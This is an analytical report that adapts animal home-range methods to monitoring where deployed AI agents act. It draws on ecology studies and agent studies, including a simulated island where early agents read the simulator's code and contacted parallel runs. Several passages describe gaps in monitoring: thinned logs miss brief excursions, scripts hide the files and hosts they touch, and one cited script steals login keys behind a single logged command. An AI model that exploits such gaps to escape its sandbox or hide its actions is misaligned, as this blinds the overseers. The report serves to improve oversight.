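Two of the method's developers, Fleming and Calabrese, took part in this comparison. Their involvement is less of a concern because the score depends on where the animals went later, not on whether the method's model is right. But a median near 95% shows only that the method has little bias across many animals. The estimate for any one animal can still be far off, as Pepper's interval shows.

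The test also assumes that the animal behaved the same way in both halves. In a later study of 757 mammals, the researchers compared the movement models fitted to each half and excluded 160 animals whose models differed significantly. An operator can run the same test on an agent's log, but would be most interested in the cases the ecologists excluded. If only 80% of the later actions fell inside the earlier range, the estimated range might be too narrow or the agent might have changed, and the operator could not tell which from the percentage alone.

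### Large animals and long tasks

That later study, *Effects of body size on estimation of mammalian area requirements* (Noonan, Fleming and colleagues, 2020), covered 61 species weighing from 0.4 to 4,000 kilograms. All but one of its 757 tracks were significantly autocorrelated. Conventional kernels underestimated home ranges by an average of 13.6% for mammals under 10 kilograms and 46.0% for those over 100 kilograms.

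The bias grows with body size because larger animals tend to have larger ranges, which take longer to cross, so a track of a given duration includes fewer crossings. Researchers tracked the larger animals for longer, but not long enough to make up for this.

The length of an agent's typical task probably plays the same role as an animal's body size. Suppose two agents each log 10,000 steps over 20 days. One answers support tickets around the clock, and its position has a correlation time of an hour. The other works on software projects, with a correlation time of five days. The support agent's log is equivalent to about 480 independent records, and its naive bandwidth is 1.7 times too small. The project agent's log is equivalent to only four, and its naive bandwidth is 3.7 times too small. The naive estimate is therefore worst for agents that work on long tasks, and counting log entries doesn't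 reveal the difference.

Noonan and colleagues found that thinning the data until the remaining records were nearly independent made kernel range estimates worse. They kept one location every $3\tau$, since about 95% of the correlation has gone by then, and lost 93% of the data on average. About a fifth of the animals had two locations or fewer left, too few for any estimate. Among the rest, the thinned 95% ranges contained a median of 85.1% of later locations, compared with 88.3% for a plain kernel on the full data. The autocorrelated method reached 95.2%, with no detectable effect of body size.

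No method can make up for a log that is too short. Mongolian gazelles take a few months to cross their ranges and live for at most about ten years, so Silva and colleagues say a large effective sample is impossible however long the study lasts. *Spatial ecology to strengthen invasive snake management on islands* kept only snakes with an effective sample size above 10. By that standard, the project agent would need a log of more than 50 days, and its operator might replace the underlying model before then.

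### Whether agents have ranges at all

All of this assumes that the agent stays within some finite range, which is far from certain. A coding agent assigned to one repository has good reason to keep returning to the same files, but a research agent that gets a new topic every morning may never go back to a page it has read. Since people usually choose an agent's tasks, it may move around only because its tasks change. A deployment can also work on one product for months and then switch to another, much as Burt's animals gave up one range for another. Kernel methods handle such cases poorly. Silva and colleagues list nomadic animals and changing patterns of use among the cases where these methods fail.

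The closest evidence comes from *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Tacheny ran a small language model in two loops, using each output as the next input. Both loops started from the same sentence about the power of music and ran for 50 rounds. Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning in one loop, and to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea in the other. Tacheny then turned each output into an embedding and measured similarity on a scale adjusted to match human ratings, where 1 means the same meaning.

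The rewriting loop stabilized, with each sentence having a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 to the one before and similarity to the original settling near 0.75. At medium strictness, a clustering program found one stable group up to round 18 and another from round 21 to the end. The negation loop kept changing, with similarities of mostly 0.2 to 0.6 between successive sentences and mostly below 0.2 to the original. The program found no clusters in it at any setting.

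So the same model can settle or keep moving depending on its instructions, which is a reason to estimate ranges for a deployment rather than for a model. But the loops had no tools and no task, and the experiment used only two prompts and one starting sentence. The absence of clusters is also weaker evidence of a large range than it seems, because the program required a similarity of at least 0.8 between successive outputs. A loop that alternated forever between two opposite sentences would have no clusters, even though its range would be tiny.

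Tacheny describes the second kind of movement as unbounded, but the embeddings all have length one, so they lie on a sphere, where distances are limited. This is also a problem for the variogram, because two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared distance is about 2. An agent that never repeated itself would therefore still produce a variogram that leveled off at about half that value, or 1. A plateau in embedding space is good evidence of a home range only if it is well below the level for unrelated texts, which the analyst can measure directly.

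### How many dimensions a log can support

Describing even a settled agent may take more coordinates than a kernel estimate can handle. If the true distribution is a round Gaussian and the analyst knows the best bandwidth, the analyst can directly calculate how many independent records are needed to keep the mean squared error at the center below 10% of the squared density there.

| Dimensions | Independent records needed |
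|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

The agent with 10,000 steps and an effective sample size of 20 barely has enough data for two dimensions. These figures are optimistic for estimating a 95% boundary, because records are much sparser near the boundary than at the center.

With large samples, the expected squared error over the whole map shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 2.8 times as many records in two dimensions and about $10^{29}$ times as many in a 384-dimensional embedding. Kernels on raw embeddings are therefore infeasible. An analyst has to either project the embeddings to fewer dimensions, which can hide departures just as it can with polygons, or start from two or three measured features.

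### Sea otters on land

Smoothing also puts probability in places where the individual cannot go. *Permissible Home Range Estimation (PHRE) in Restricted Habitats* (Tarjan and Tinker, 2016) estimated ranges for 126 sea otters, which rarely go more than a few meters inland. With an ordinary kernel, every range included some land, and the median share on land was 13.6%. Local convex hulls reduced the median to 2.7%, but in the worst case more than half the range was on land.

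Correcting for autocorrelation widens the kernels, which can make them spill even farther over a boundary. Péron estimated the range of a zebra that was reluctant to cross a railway. The naive 95% range was 117 square kilometers. Correcting for autocorrelation raised it to 265, including much land beyond the tracks. When Péron built the railway and the zebra's habitat preferences into the kernels, the area fell to 190, but the full calculation was too slow for routine use.

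Silva and colleagues consider spillover a smaller problem than autocorrelation, and they are probably right when it comes to the size of a range. But an agent's operator may care more about where an error falls than how large it is. The commands to read a file and to delete it share most of their words, so their embeddings are probably close together. If an agent has read the file hundreds of times and never deleted it, a kernel may still give deletion a fairly high density, and the first deletion would then fall inside the 95% range.

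Tarjan and Tinker corrected the otters' ranges by changing the coordinates before smoothing. They replaced latitude and longitude with position along the coast and the logarithm of the distance from shore. The logarithm goes to minus infinity at the waterline, so no kernel can extend onto land. Two bays on opposite sides of a peninsula are no longer close together, because position is measured along the coast. The simplest equivalent for an agent would be to map reading and deleting separately, so that reading adds no density to deletion.

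## A fisher located every two minutes: Brownian bridges

A kernel spreads probability around each recorded location but does not account for the route to the next one. If a collar records an animal on one side of a valley at noon and on the other side an hour later, a narrow kernel may give the valley floor almost no density, even though the animal must have crossed it. A Brownian bridge assigns probability to the ground between consecutive locations. Bullard proposed the idea in a 1999 master's thesis, and *Analyzing animal movements using Brownian bridges* (Horne, Garton and colleagues, 2007) developed it into a method for tracking data.

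Brownian motion is purely random movement, with every direction equally likely at every moment. The analyst considers all the random paths that start at one recorded location and reach the next one on time. On average these paths follow the straight line between the two locations at a constant speed, and they usually spread out most midway. If the gap lasts $T$ minutes and a fraction $\alpha$ of it has passed, the variance of the animal's position along each axis is

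$$\sigma^2(\alpha)=T\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_m^2+(1-\alpha)^2\delta_0^2+\alpha^2\delta_1^2,$$

as Buchin, Sijben and colleagues (2015), in *Deriving movement properties and the effect of the environment*, set out. The motion variance $\sigma_m^2$ measures how much the animal wanders per minute, while $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ are the standard deviations of the errors in the two recorded locations.

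Suppose the motion variance is 4 square meters per minute and the collar makes no errors. Midway through a 60-minute gap, the variance is $60\times\tfrac14\times4=60$, so the standard deviation is about 7.7 meters. Midway through a 2-minute gap, the variance is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4 meters. Without location error, a bridge is always widest in the middle, but location error can reverse this. If the error in each recorded location has a standard deviation of 3 meters, the two-minute bridge is narrower in the middle (2.5 meters) than at its ends (3 meters), because two imprecise locations give a better estimate of the animal's position than one.

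To estimate the motion variance, the analyst leaves out every second location, measures how far each one lies from the line between its neighbors, and picks the variance that makes those distances most likely. Averaging the bridges over the whole track gives a map of where the animal probably spent its time.

Few animals move the same way all day, so a single motion variance suits few of them. For migrating bee-eaters, Buchin and colleagues estimated a variance of 2,965 square meters per second in flapping flight and 4,505 when the birds soared and glided. *A dynamic Brownian bridge movement model to estimate utilization distributions* (Kranstauber, Kays and colleagues, 2012) introduced the dynamic version of the model, which slides a window along the track and lets the variance change wherever the data support a break.

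Real animals also move in a more directed way than Brownian motion predicts. Kranstauber, Safi and Bartumeus (2014), in *Bivariate Gaussian bridges*, tested seven tracks from six species. If the movement had been Brownian, about 2.5% of segments would have been more directed than the test's upper limit. On average 66% were, ranging from 40% for one of the two fishers to 92% for a fruit bat. A model that allowed different amounts of spread along and across the line of travel raised the estimated density at withheld locations by about 10% for the fishers and 81% for a turkey vulture. The Brownian assumption matters more over longer gaps between locations, as *Is there a single best estimator?* notes, because the animal has more time to move non-randomly.

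### Where an animal was and where it lives

A map made from bridges looks much like a kernel map, and many ecologists have read it as a home range. Alston and colleagues argue that it answers a different question. A kernel or a polygon estimates the range distribution, which describes where the animal will be found in the long run if it keeps behaving the same way. A bridge estimates the occurrence distribution, which describes where the animal may have been during the tracking period, given its recorded locations. In symbols,

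$$p_{\text{occ}}(r)=\frac{1}{t_n-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_n}p(r,t\mid\text{data})\,dt,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_n$ are the times of the first and last records and $p(r,t\mid\text{data})$ is the probability density of the animal being at $r$ at time $t$, given all the records.

Alston and colleagues compare the occurrence distribution to a confidence interval and the range distribution to a prediction interval. As a biologist weighs more fishers, the confidence interval for their average weight shrinks toward zero. The prediction interval for the next fisher's weight stays wide because fishers differ in weight. In the same way, more frequent locations leave less doubt about the path an animal took, so its occurrence area shrinks. With perfect, continuous tracking, the occurrence distribution would be the path itself, which has no area.

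They demonstrated this with a fisher in New York, located roughly every two minutes for 19 days. They thinned its track in stages from about 720 locations a day to about 2, and estimated the range and occurrence areas at each stage. They used the autocorrelated kernel method for the range, and a more general form of the bridge that can use other movement models for occurrence. The two areas were similar at about two locations a day. As locations became more frequent, the range area stayed fairly stable while the occurrence area fell, reaching about 20% of the range area at about 720 locations a day.

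The fisher's true range is unknown, so they also simulated animals with known ranges. Over 256 simulated days, the occurrence area fell toward zero as the tracking rate rose from 1 to 128 locations a day. Longer tracking increased the area, since an animal gradually covers more of its range. But even after more than 4,000 range crossings (11 years at one a day), the occurrence area was still well below the true one. The estimators used the same kind of model that generated the simulated tracks, so the gap can't be due to a poor model.

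The results were similar for the 369 animals in the earlier kernel comparison. For nearly all of them, the occurrence area was smaller than the range area, usually much smaller. Alston and colleagues then estimated both areas from the first half of each track and checked them against the second half. As before, the range areas contained about the right share of later locations on average, but the occurrence areas contained too few. The shortfall was especially large when locations were frequent and the animal had crossed its range only a few times.

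This is strong evidence against using bridges to measure a home range, but not against using them to estimate where an animal went during the tracking period. A fair test of such an occurrence estimate would withhold some locations from within that period and check whether the estimated area contains them. Some ecologists have used the same test to compare home-range estimators, and Alston and colleagues think this has made small, tight-fitting ranges look more accurate than they are.

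The two are easy to confuse, as Buchin and colleagues' own study of vervet monkeys shows. They applied dynamic bridges to 465 hourly locations collected over a month and outlined a "ranging area" of 1.3 square kilometers. By Alston and colleagues' definitions this is an occurrence area, so a collar recording every two minutes would probably have given a smaller figure for the same monkeys in the same month.

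### More detailed logs, smaller areas

A full agent log is close to the limit of continuous tracking. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) recorded the start time, duration and status of each model call, tool call and handover between agents. A typical run had tens to a few hundred of these records. If such a log contains every action, there is no unknown path between them to estimate. There is also no location error when the location is a named file or web page. The occurrence distribution is then a list of the places the agent used and how much it used each one.

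Ecologists use bridges to estimate how likely an animal is to have crossed a road or visited a particular site. An operator with a complete log can answer the same sort of question about an agent by searching that list. But the list has no area in a continuous space, however widely the agent ranged.

Bridging software would still produce an area from the timestamps, because it treats every pause as time spent traveling. In the coding agent's log from the start of this report, 436 seconds passed between the first test run and the request for the Python manual, and 11 seconds between that request and the next edit. If the analyst gave those actions coordinates and a single motion variance, the bridge over the longer pause would be about six times as wide, even if the agent was only waiting. Counting steps instead of seconds removes both this problem and the bridge, since there is no time between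 step 4 and step 5.

The greater danger is comparing areas across a change in logging. Suppose an operator moves from two snapshots a day to one every two minutes, and the agent's real range doubles in the same month. If the estimates behaved like the fisher's, the occurrence area would fall to about 40% of its previous size. An alarm set to detect growth would not go off, and the operator might report to management that the agent had become more focused.

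Finer logging also shrinks a naive kernel estimate, but that shrinkage is an error that modeling the autocorrelation corrects. A bridge's area correctly shrinks as the operator knows the agent's path more precisely, and no correction can turn that area into an estimate of the range.

### Filling a gap in a log

Bridges could be more useful where records are missing. Tracking collars often fail to get a location, and Kranstauber and colleagues designed their dynamic version partly to handle such gaps. Agent logs have gaps too, but many of them differ from those in collar data.

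*Traccia* (2026) describes monitoring software for AI systems that sets default sampling rates and limits the nesting of recorded operations to ten levels. If an agent starts a helper, which starts another, and so on, the deepest actions may be missing from the log even when the top level is fully recorded. A Brownian bridge between two top-level actions would not recover them.

Sampling can also remove whole runs. *Gleaner* (2026) examines this in software built from many small services, where each trace records the handling of one request. Conventional samplers favor traces that are slow or have an unusual structure and discard those that look routine. In one example, a trace had a normal duration and a success status, so such a sampler would have discarded it, even though it contained an error message that revealed a serious configuration failure. If an operator samples agent runs this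 way, a bridge from the end of one retained run to the start of the next may connect two unrelated tasks. The retained runs would also overrepresent unusual behavior, or at least the kinds the sampler can detect.

The closest match to a failed collar is an interruption within a run. Suppose the recording system goes down for ten minutes, and we know what the agent did before and after. A bridge might suggest what the agent did in between, provided that the agent moves through nearby places to reach distant ones, as a fisher must. But an agent can go from a tax module to a web page in one call.

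The best test so far suggests that coding agents don't move through a code base this way. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 episodes, across 12 repositories, in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a reported problem. They measured closeness on the dependency graph, which links files that rely on one another. The files an agent used in an episode tended to cluster on this graph. But when the researchers compared the agents' moves with a baseline confined to the same working region, the graph did not explain which file came next.

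So the agents had something like a working area, but they did not appear to cross it one neighboring file at a time. This supports estimating their ranges but weakens the case for using Brownian bridges. Alston and colleagues point out that we can't tell much from a bridge about unrecorded locations unless successive positions are detectably related. The dependency graph is only one way to measure distance, though, and agents doing other kinds of work might move more gradually.

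He and colleagues found that the file paths that had just appeared in the agent's tool results predicted its next action better. A search that lists a distant file effectively puts it within one step, and a different search would put other files within one step. An analyst filling a gap in the log should therefore look first at the last result before the gap, which may be more informative than any map with fixed distances.

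Some moves between files recur. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) lists the most frequent ones as "transition corridors". In the code of Flask, a web framework, agents moved from the main application file to a related one 20 times across 17 runs. The name recalls the corridors that migrating animals follow, but an agent crosses no ground between one file and the next.

An analyst could still use such counts to build a bridge without distances. If the log shows the agent at file $A$, then one missing step, then file $C$, the probability that it used file $B$ in between is

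$$P(B\mid A,C)=\frac{P(A\to B)\,P(B\to C)}{\sum_X P(A\to X)\,P(X\to C)},$$

assuming that each move depends only on the current file. Suppose that from $A$ the agent goes to $B$ 60% of the time and to $D$ 40%, and that it goes on to $C$ from $B$ half the time but from $D$ only 10% of the time. The products are 0.30 and 0.04, so the missing step was at $B$ with a probability of about 88%. Without some allowance for the unseen, however, this method gives zero probability to any file the agent had never used before, so it would always fill the gap with familiar behavior. It might help to reconstruct a routine run, but it would be useless for finding out whether the agent did something new while nobody was recording.

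### Spaces built for bridges

As Tacheny notes, an agent loop moves from one text to another, and the analyst projects those texts into the embedding space afterward. Although that space is continuous, unlike a set of files, the points between two embeddings may not correspond to any action. A bridge between them therefore has the same weakness as a hull around them.

Researchers can train an embedding to make bridges fit better. *Language modeling via stochastic processes* (2022) trained a text encoder on sets of three sentences from the same document, so that the middle one fell at the position expected from a Brownian bridge between the other two. It also used middle sentences from other documents as contrasting examples. *BBScore* (2023) mapped new texts into an embedding space of this kind. Human writing and text from ChatGPT and Llama 2 followed paths resembling a bridge, while documents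 with shuffled sentences gave a flat line. These paths were averages over many documents, so the path of any one document could wander much more.

The same training might work on agent logs, though neither paper tried it. The resulting space could help to judge whether a run proceeds in a familiar order, as it did for documents when their sentences were shuffled. It would be poorly suited to measuring a range, because the encoder learns to make ordinary sequences look smooth and its distances depend on which sequences it saw in training. New behavior could be placed almost anywhere in the space.

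### What sampling does to steps and turns

Ecologists also describe movement by its step lengths and the turns between steps, and both depend on how often the collar records a location. Bailey and Claridge (2026), in *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks*, worked out the effect of keeping only every second location. They studied walks in which the animal tends to keep its heading and each turn is independent of the last.

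If every original step has length $\ell$ and the animal turns by an angle $\theta$ at the omitted location, the new step has length $2\ell\cos(\theta/2)$. This is $2\ell$ if the animal goes straight and about $1.4\ell$ if it turns a right angle. If the animal goes out and comes straight back, the new step has length zero and the trip disappears from the track. When turns in all directions are equally likely, thinning by half removes about 36% of the apparent distance traveled.

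The new turn at a location combines the original turn there with half of the turn before it and half of the turn after it:

$$\theta'_t=\theta_t+\tfrac12\theta_{t-1}+\tfrac12\theta_{t+1}.$$

When the original turns are independent and small enough not to wrap around the circle, thinning the track by half makes the variance of the turns 1.5 times as large, so the animal looks more erratic than it was. Two successive new turns also each include half of the same omitted turn, which gives them a correlation of one sixth even though the original turns had none. Bailey and Claridge suggest that this sharing explains the artificial autocorrelation that Nams found in simulations in 2013. Their result is exact for steps of equal length thinned by half. For thinning by four, eight and higher powers of two, their approximation is close but depends on a fitted parameter and is quite sensitive to its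 value.

Turns have no meaning for an agent that jumps between files, but a log can still miss its short trips. An agent that works in its own folder, opens one outside file and returns has made such a trip. If the logging system keeps every tenth call, a single outside call has a one in ten chance of appearing in the log. The records on either side of a missed call would show the agent in its usual folder, so any bridge between them would place it there too.

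Deliberate thinning can also be useful. Bailey and Claridge compared the turns in beetle tracks before and after thinning to tell whether each beetle was following a fixed direction or merely tending to keep its heading. For the four beetles they show, the results agreed with those of an earlier method that needed many simulations. An operator with a complete log can also thin it in stages, as Alston and colleagues did with the fisher, and recompute the range each time. If the area changes steadily with the amount of thinning, the operator shouldn't compare areas between deployments that log at different rates.

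## Thirteen coding agents on a simulated island: agents with real coordinates

*Is this machine playing?*, published in October 2026, comes closer to animal tracking than any other study of AI agents. Six researchers at MIT gave coding agents a simulated body and recorded its position for 30 hours. An agent with a simulated body has to walk from place to place, whereas a coding agent working in files can go from one to any other in a single step.

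The agent, named Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. It controls a figure on a 110-meter island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It receives a text list of every object's position, size and color, but no images, and it acts through six commands (move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw). It has no assigned task. Its instructions describe it as curious and easily bored, and whenever it stops, a program prompts it to continue doing whatever it wants.

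Thirteen copies of the agent ran separately from the same starting state. Every hour the software cleared each copy's conversation and restored the island to its initial state. Only the agent's own files were kept, including a diary of events and notes on facts and techniques. The researchers added these resets because agents tended to fall into idle loops after a few hours.

### Thirteen histories from one starting point

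The researchers began as ethologists do, by watching replays and listing the activities that recurred. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 read the transcripts and label every stretch by activity. The agents stacked towers, climbed, laid out patterns on the ground, ran experiments and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, the highest point on the island, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It spent most of its run arranging cubes into pictures, such as a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat.

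These agents had the same model, instructions and world. So an operator who finds that two deployments of one model have different ranges can't conclude that someone set them up differently.

The researchers compiled a second catalog from what each agent wrote in its files. These notes can be wrong. For example, Agent 10 recorded that it had kept two blocks in the air for ten cycles of juggling. It then tried fifty cycles and noticed that all fifty had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It had mostly been catching each block just after letting go. Such claims can be checked against recordings of the world, which show that all eight agents that reported climbing the Spire did climb it.

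Agents running other models did fewer kinds of things. Only one of the five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported building a tower, and none of the five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 reported making a ground pattern. Five more Claude agents ran without the description of Eko as curious, and their range of activities was not clearly different from that of the other Claude agents, so the description probably doesn't explain the difference between companies' models. The harness could explain it, since each company's model ran in its own coding software.

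### Reading the heatmaps

The study includes heatmaps of where agents 9 and 12 spent their 30 hours. To make one, an analyst divides the ground into cells and counts the records in each. If $n_c$ of the $n$ records fall in cell $c$, the share of time spent there is

$$\hat p_c=\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

The heatmap is a raw utilization distribution, with no smoothing and no allowance for autocorrelation. The software saved the position at every tick of the simulation, so the heatmap is an occurrence distribution with no gaps to fill. Its area depends on the cell size. A straight 100-meter walk crosses about 100 one-meter squares, which cover 100 square meters, or about 10 ten-meter squares, which cover 1,000 square meters.

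A home-range analysis would add an estimate of the area the agent would use in the long run, with a confidence interval. That would help show whether agents 9 and 12 differ by more than two 30-hour samples of the same behavior could differ by chance. The recordings are public, but no one appears to have published such an analysis.

The main obstacle is the reset, which makes Eko's body reappear at the starting point without travelling there. An animal that sleeps in a den also starts each day from the same place, but it walks home. Eko's body also reappears at the starting point when it walks off the edge of the island. Agent 9 used this by laying the ring at the starting point and stepping off the edge, so that it reappeared inside the ring. Movement software would treat each of these returns as an impossibly fast journey, so the analyst would have to cut the track at every one.

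Cutting the track doesn't make it stationary, which would require the agent's position to have the same distribution at all times. Just after a reset, the agent is always near the start. Suppose it moves by the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process described earlier, with the starting point as its center. At a time $t$ after a reset, the variance of its position along each axis is

$$\sigma^2\left(1-e^{-2t/\tau}\right),$$

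where $\sigma^2$ is the variance it would have without resets and $\tau$ is its correlation time. Averaged over the hour, this is 75% of $\sigma^2$ if the correlation time is half an hour and only 37% if it is two hours. The resets would make the range of a slow-moving agent look much smaller than it would otherwise be.

The hourly resets also undermine the usual check for range residency. An agent that wandered at random would have no home range, but its variogram would still level off because it never has more than an hour to move away. The shoreline has a similar effect because it limits how far the agent can go. The analyst could compute the variogram within single hours, but could not then detect movement patterns that take longer than an hour.

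Treating each hour as one independent excursion would give a sample of 30 per agent. Even 30 is too high, because the memory files carry information from one hour to the next. Agent 12, for example, would start a session by reviewing the figures it had already built and then choose a new one.

### Learning to jump

Agent 12 stayed on the ground because it had written in its notes that "Climbing is a dead end". It had concluded from early measurements that a jump lifted it only about two centimeters, and it marked this as verified. The other 12 agents got onto the platforms by jumping and then moving while in the air, and they all recorded this technique.

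This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by deleting the belief from agent 12's files. They ran such tests on three other agents. When they erased every mention in agent 2's notes of a way to make extra cubes, its average fell from six towers an hour to two, while its scores on three other tasks did not change significantly. When they erased agent 7's false belief that it should build towers by throwing blocks, its towers got taller. So written notes do control what these agents can do, and probably controlled where agent 12 went.

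A new technique can therefore let an agent reach new areas, which breaks stationarity in a way that trimming the track cannot fix. Agent 11 first reached the Spire in hour 30. A range estimated from its first 15 hours would have missed the Spire with any estimator, because the agent did not yet know how to get there.

However, the change might barely affect the estimated area. According to agent 9's notes, the top of the Spire is only four meters by four, so the hardest climb on the island adds at most 16 square meters to a flat map. If an agent stood there for a few minutes in 30 hours, its 95% area could easily leave out the whole Spire. Smoothing causes the opposite error for agent 12, because a kernel estimate would spread probability from the surrounding ground onto platforms the agent never climbed, much as ordinary kernels include land in the ranges of sea otters. An analyst interested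 in climbing should include height as a coordinate or map each platform separately.

Skill and range grow together in animals too. In *Developmental stage shapes the realized energy landscape for a flight specialist*, Nourani, Faure and colleagues (2024) followed 55 young golden eagles in the Alps for up to three years after they left their parents' territories. Eagles learn to soar on rising air, and a model fitted to the birds' flights predicted that the share of the region they could cross with little energy rose from 0.038% to 81%. They used only a small part of that area, partly because older eagles defend territories. An agent's operator should likewise distinguish the places an agent has learned to reach from the places it regularly goes, since a home range describes only the second.

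*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case in software. Its agents were small neural networks, not language models, and learned by trial and error to find food and water and avoid predators on a grid of 96 by 96 cells. Early in training they mostly stayed near the starting point. After about 20,000 rounds they abruptly began to travel farther, and also made tools much more often. Once trained, an agent placed in a new arena looped outward from its starting point until it had covered most of the ground, then began returning to places where it had found food. It also occasionally returned to the starting point without being reset, which makes its starting point more like a real den than Eko's starting point is.

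### Why the activity curve has to level off

The MIT researchers also plotted how many distinct activity labels each agent had accumulated as the hours passed. Ecologists draw similar curves for the species found in a forest, and a curve that levels off suggests that few remain to be found. Here it would level off regardless. The list has 20 named activities and five categories for anything else, such as "other sport". If each labeled stretch is an independent draw in which label $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of distinct labels after $n$ stretches is

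$$E[S_n]=\sum_{i=1}^{25}\left(1-(1-p_i)^n\right),$$

which can never exceed 25. If all the labels were equally likely, an agent would have used about 18 of them after 30 stretches and nearly all of them after 100. From then on it could invent a new game every hour without adding anything to the curve. Agent 12 made a different figure in nearly every hour of its run, but at most six labels were available for all of them. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed list limits the variety this measure can show. Statistical estimates of unseen categories don't help, because they can't count distinctions that the list doesn't make.

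With an open list, by contrast, the labeler could coin a new name for every figure, and the curve might never level off, even for an agent that did little but arrange cubes.

Curves drawn from the same list are still useful, with some caution, for comparing agents over equal periods. If the researchers compiled the list mainly by watching Claude agents, activities unique to other models would be lumped into the "other" categories. The labeling rules also merge any activity shorter than five minutes into a neighboring one. That is reasonable for describing how an agent spends a day, but it would hide the kind of brief excursion a security team looks for.

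### Coverage in other simulated worlds

Developers who build agents for simulated worlds usually measure coverage, the share of the world an agent has explored. *WISE* (Cheng and Chen, 2026) counts the map cells that an agent has visited or seen in Minecraft. On a map of 128 by 128 cells, with a budget of 10,000 steps, its agent covered 97%, compared with 67% and 19% for two earlier agents. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) similarly scores language models on how much of a hidden grid they reveal. By this standard, every Eko agent would score 100% with its first observation, because the text it receives lists everything on the island. That includes Agent 12, which saw the platforms for 30 hours without climbing one.

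Coverage also counts a cell visited once the same as a cell visited a thousand times. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a measure that takes frequency into account, the entropy of the agent's position:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of time spent in cell $c$. The quantity $e^H$ is an effective number of cells. For an agent that divides its time equally among 100 cells, it is 100. For one that spends 90% of its time in one cell and splits the rest among the other 99, it is about 2.2, even though both agents covered the same ground. Entropy is closer to a home range because it describes routine use, but coverage is more sensitive to a single visit somewhere new.

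Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, used a list of checkpoints instead of map cells. The checkpoints included reachable rooms, important objects and things the agent could do with them. They let language models explore three text-based worlds freely for up to 100 steps and measured the share of checkpoints each model found. Training Qwen3-4B, a small model, solely on task completion reduced its average share from 28.5% to 18.8%.

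| World | Steps before training | Coverage before | Steps after training | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 19.2 | 35.5% | 35.5 | 32.8% |
| Science experiments | 87.8 | 29.3% | 43.4 | 12.9% |
| Crafting | 21.9 | 20.6% | 14.5 | 10.8% |

In the science and crafting worlds, the trained model stopped sooner, so at least part of the drop reflects a smaller sample. In the household world, it took nearly twice as many steps and still found slightly less, which suggests that it was repeating itself. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly argues that agents have gaps in what they learn about their surroundings because developers usually optimize them to finish a task in as few interactions as possible.

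The effect is not inevitable. When Ye and colleagues alternated task training with practice that rewarded coverage, Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints without any of this training. Still, the effect means that a model update can shrink an agent's range as well as enlarge it, and a smaller range may only mean that the agent has stopped checking its surroundings.

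All these coverage scores require knowing the total number of cells or checkpoints. There is no such total for a deployed agent with internet access, which is one reason to estimate its home range instead.

### From the island to deployed agents

The island would be a good place to test the estimators because every position is known and researchers can restart the same agent as often as they like. They could estimate a range from the first 15 hours and check it against the next 15, as ecologists did with the 369 animals, or keep a run going long enough to measure the long-run range. They could also give an agent a new technique at a known hour and see how soon each method detects the growth in its range.

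Success there wouldn't show that the methods work on deployed agents. Unlike most deployed agents, Eko has to cross the ground between two points. It also has no assigned job, while a deployed agent's range depends heavily on the jobs people give it. Even agents with no assigned job do different things in different surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, agents without bodies settled into carrying out projects, investigating their own thinking or developing philosophical ideas, none of which has a location.

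Eko also acts in a second space, the computer it runs on. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time working on their own files or resting than acting on the island, so a position track would make them look sedentary. In early runs, before the researchers confined the agents to a sandbox, some read the source code of the simulated world, and some came across parallel runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from nearby folders that they were in an experiment. An agent's body could have been standing still on the island while the agent read those files, and a heatmap would have shown only a little more time in one cell.

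## Coding agents on real computers: ranges without coordinates

On a real computer, the places a coding agent uses are files, commands and hosts. These have names but no coordinates, so an analyst can't draw a polygon or a kernel around them without first supplying distances. The analyst can get distances from an embedding, or do without them and count files or hosts as ecologists count species. Both approaches need a log that lists the places the agent used, and an agent's own log often doesn't list them.

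### What the agent's own log leaves out

Any script an agent runs appears in the agent's log as a single command, without the files the script opened or the hosts it contacted, as with the test runs in the tax-repair log. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then does the job the agent expected. The agent's log shows only one command, which finished successfully.

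Their software, AgentSpy, runs the agent in a virtual machine and records system calls from outside the agent. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. Scripts have to make these requests too, so the record includes their activity. In one run, an agent checking a list of references for fakes wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The agent's log showed this as one action, but the system calls included 35 connections to Crossref.

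A range estimated from the agent's own log will therefore tend to be too small, and how much too small depends on how the agent works. An agent that opens fifty files one at a time has all fifty in its estimated range, but one that opens the same files with a script may have only the script. If an agent starts to write more scripts, its estimated range could shrink while its real range grows. Neither a longer log nor a correction for autocorrelation solves this, because the estimator still has no record of the missing places.

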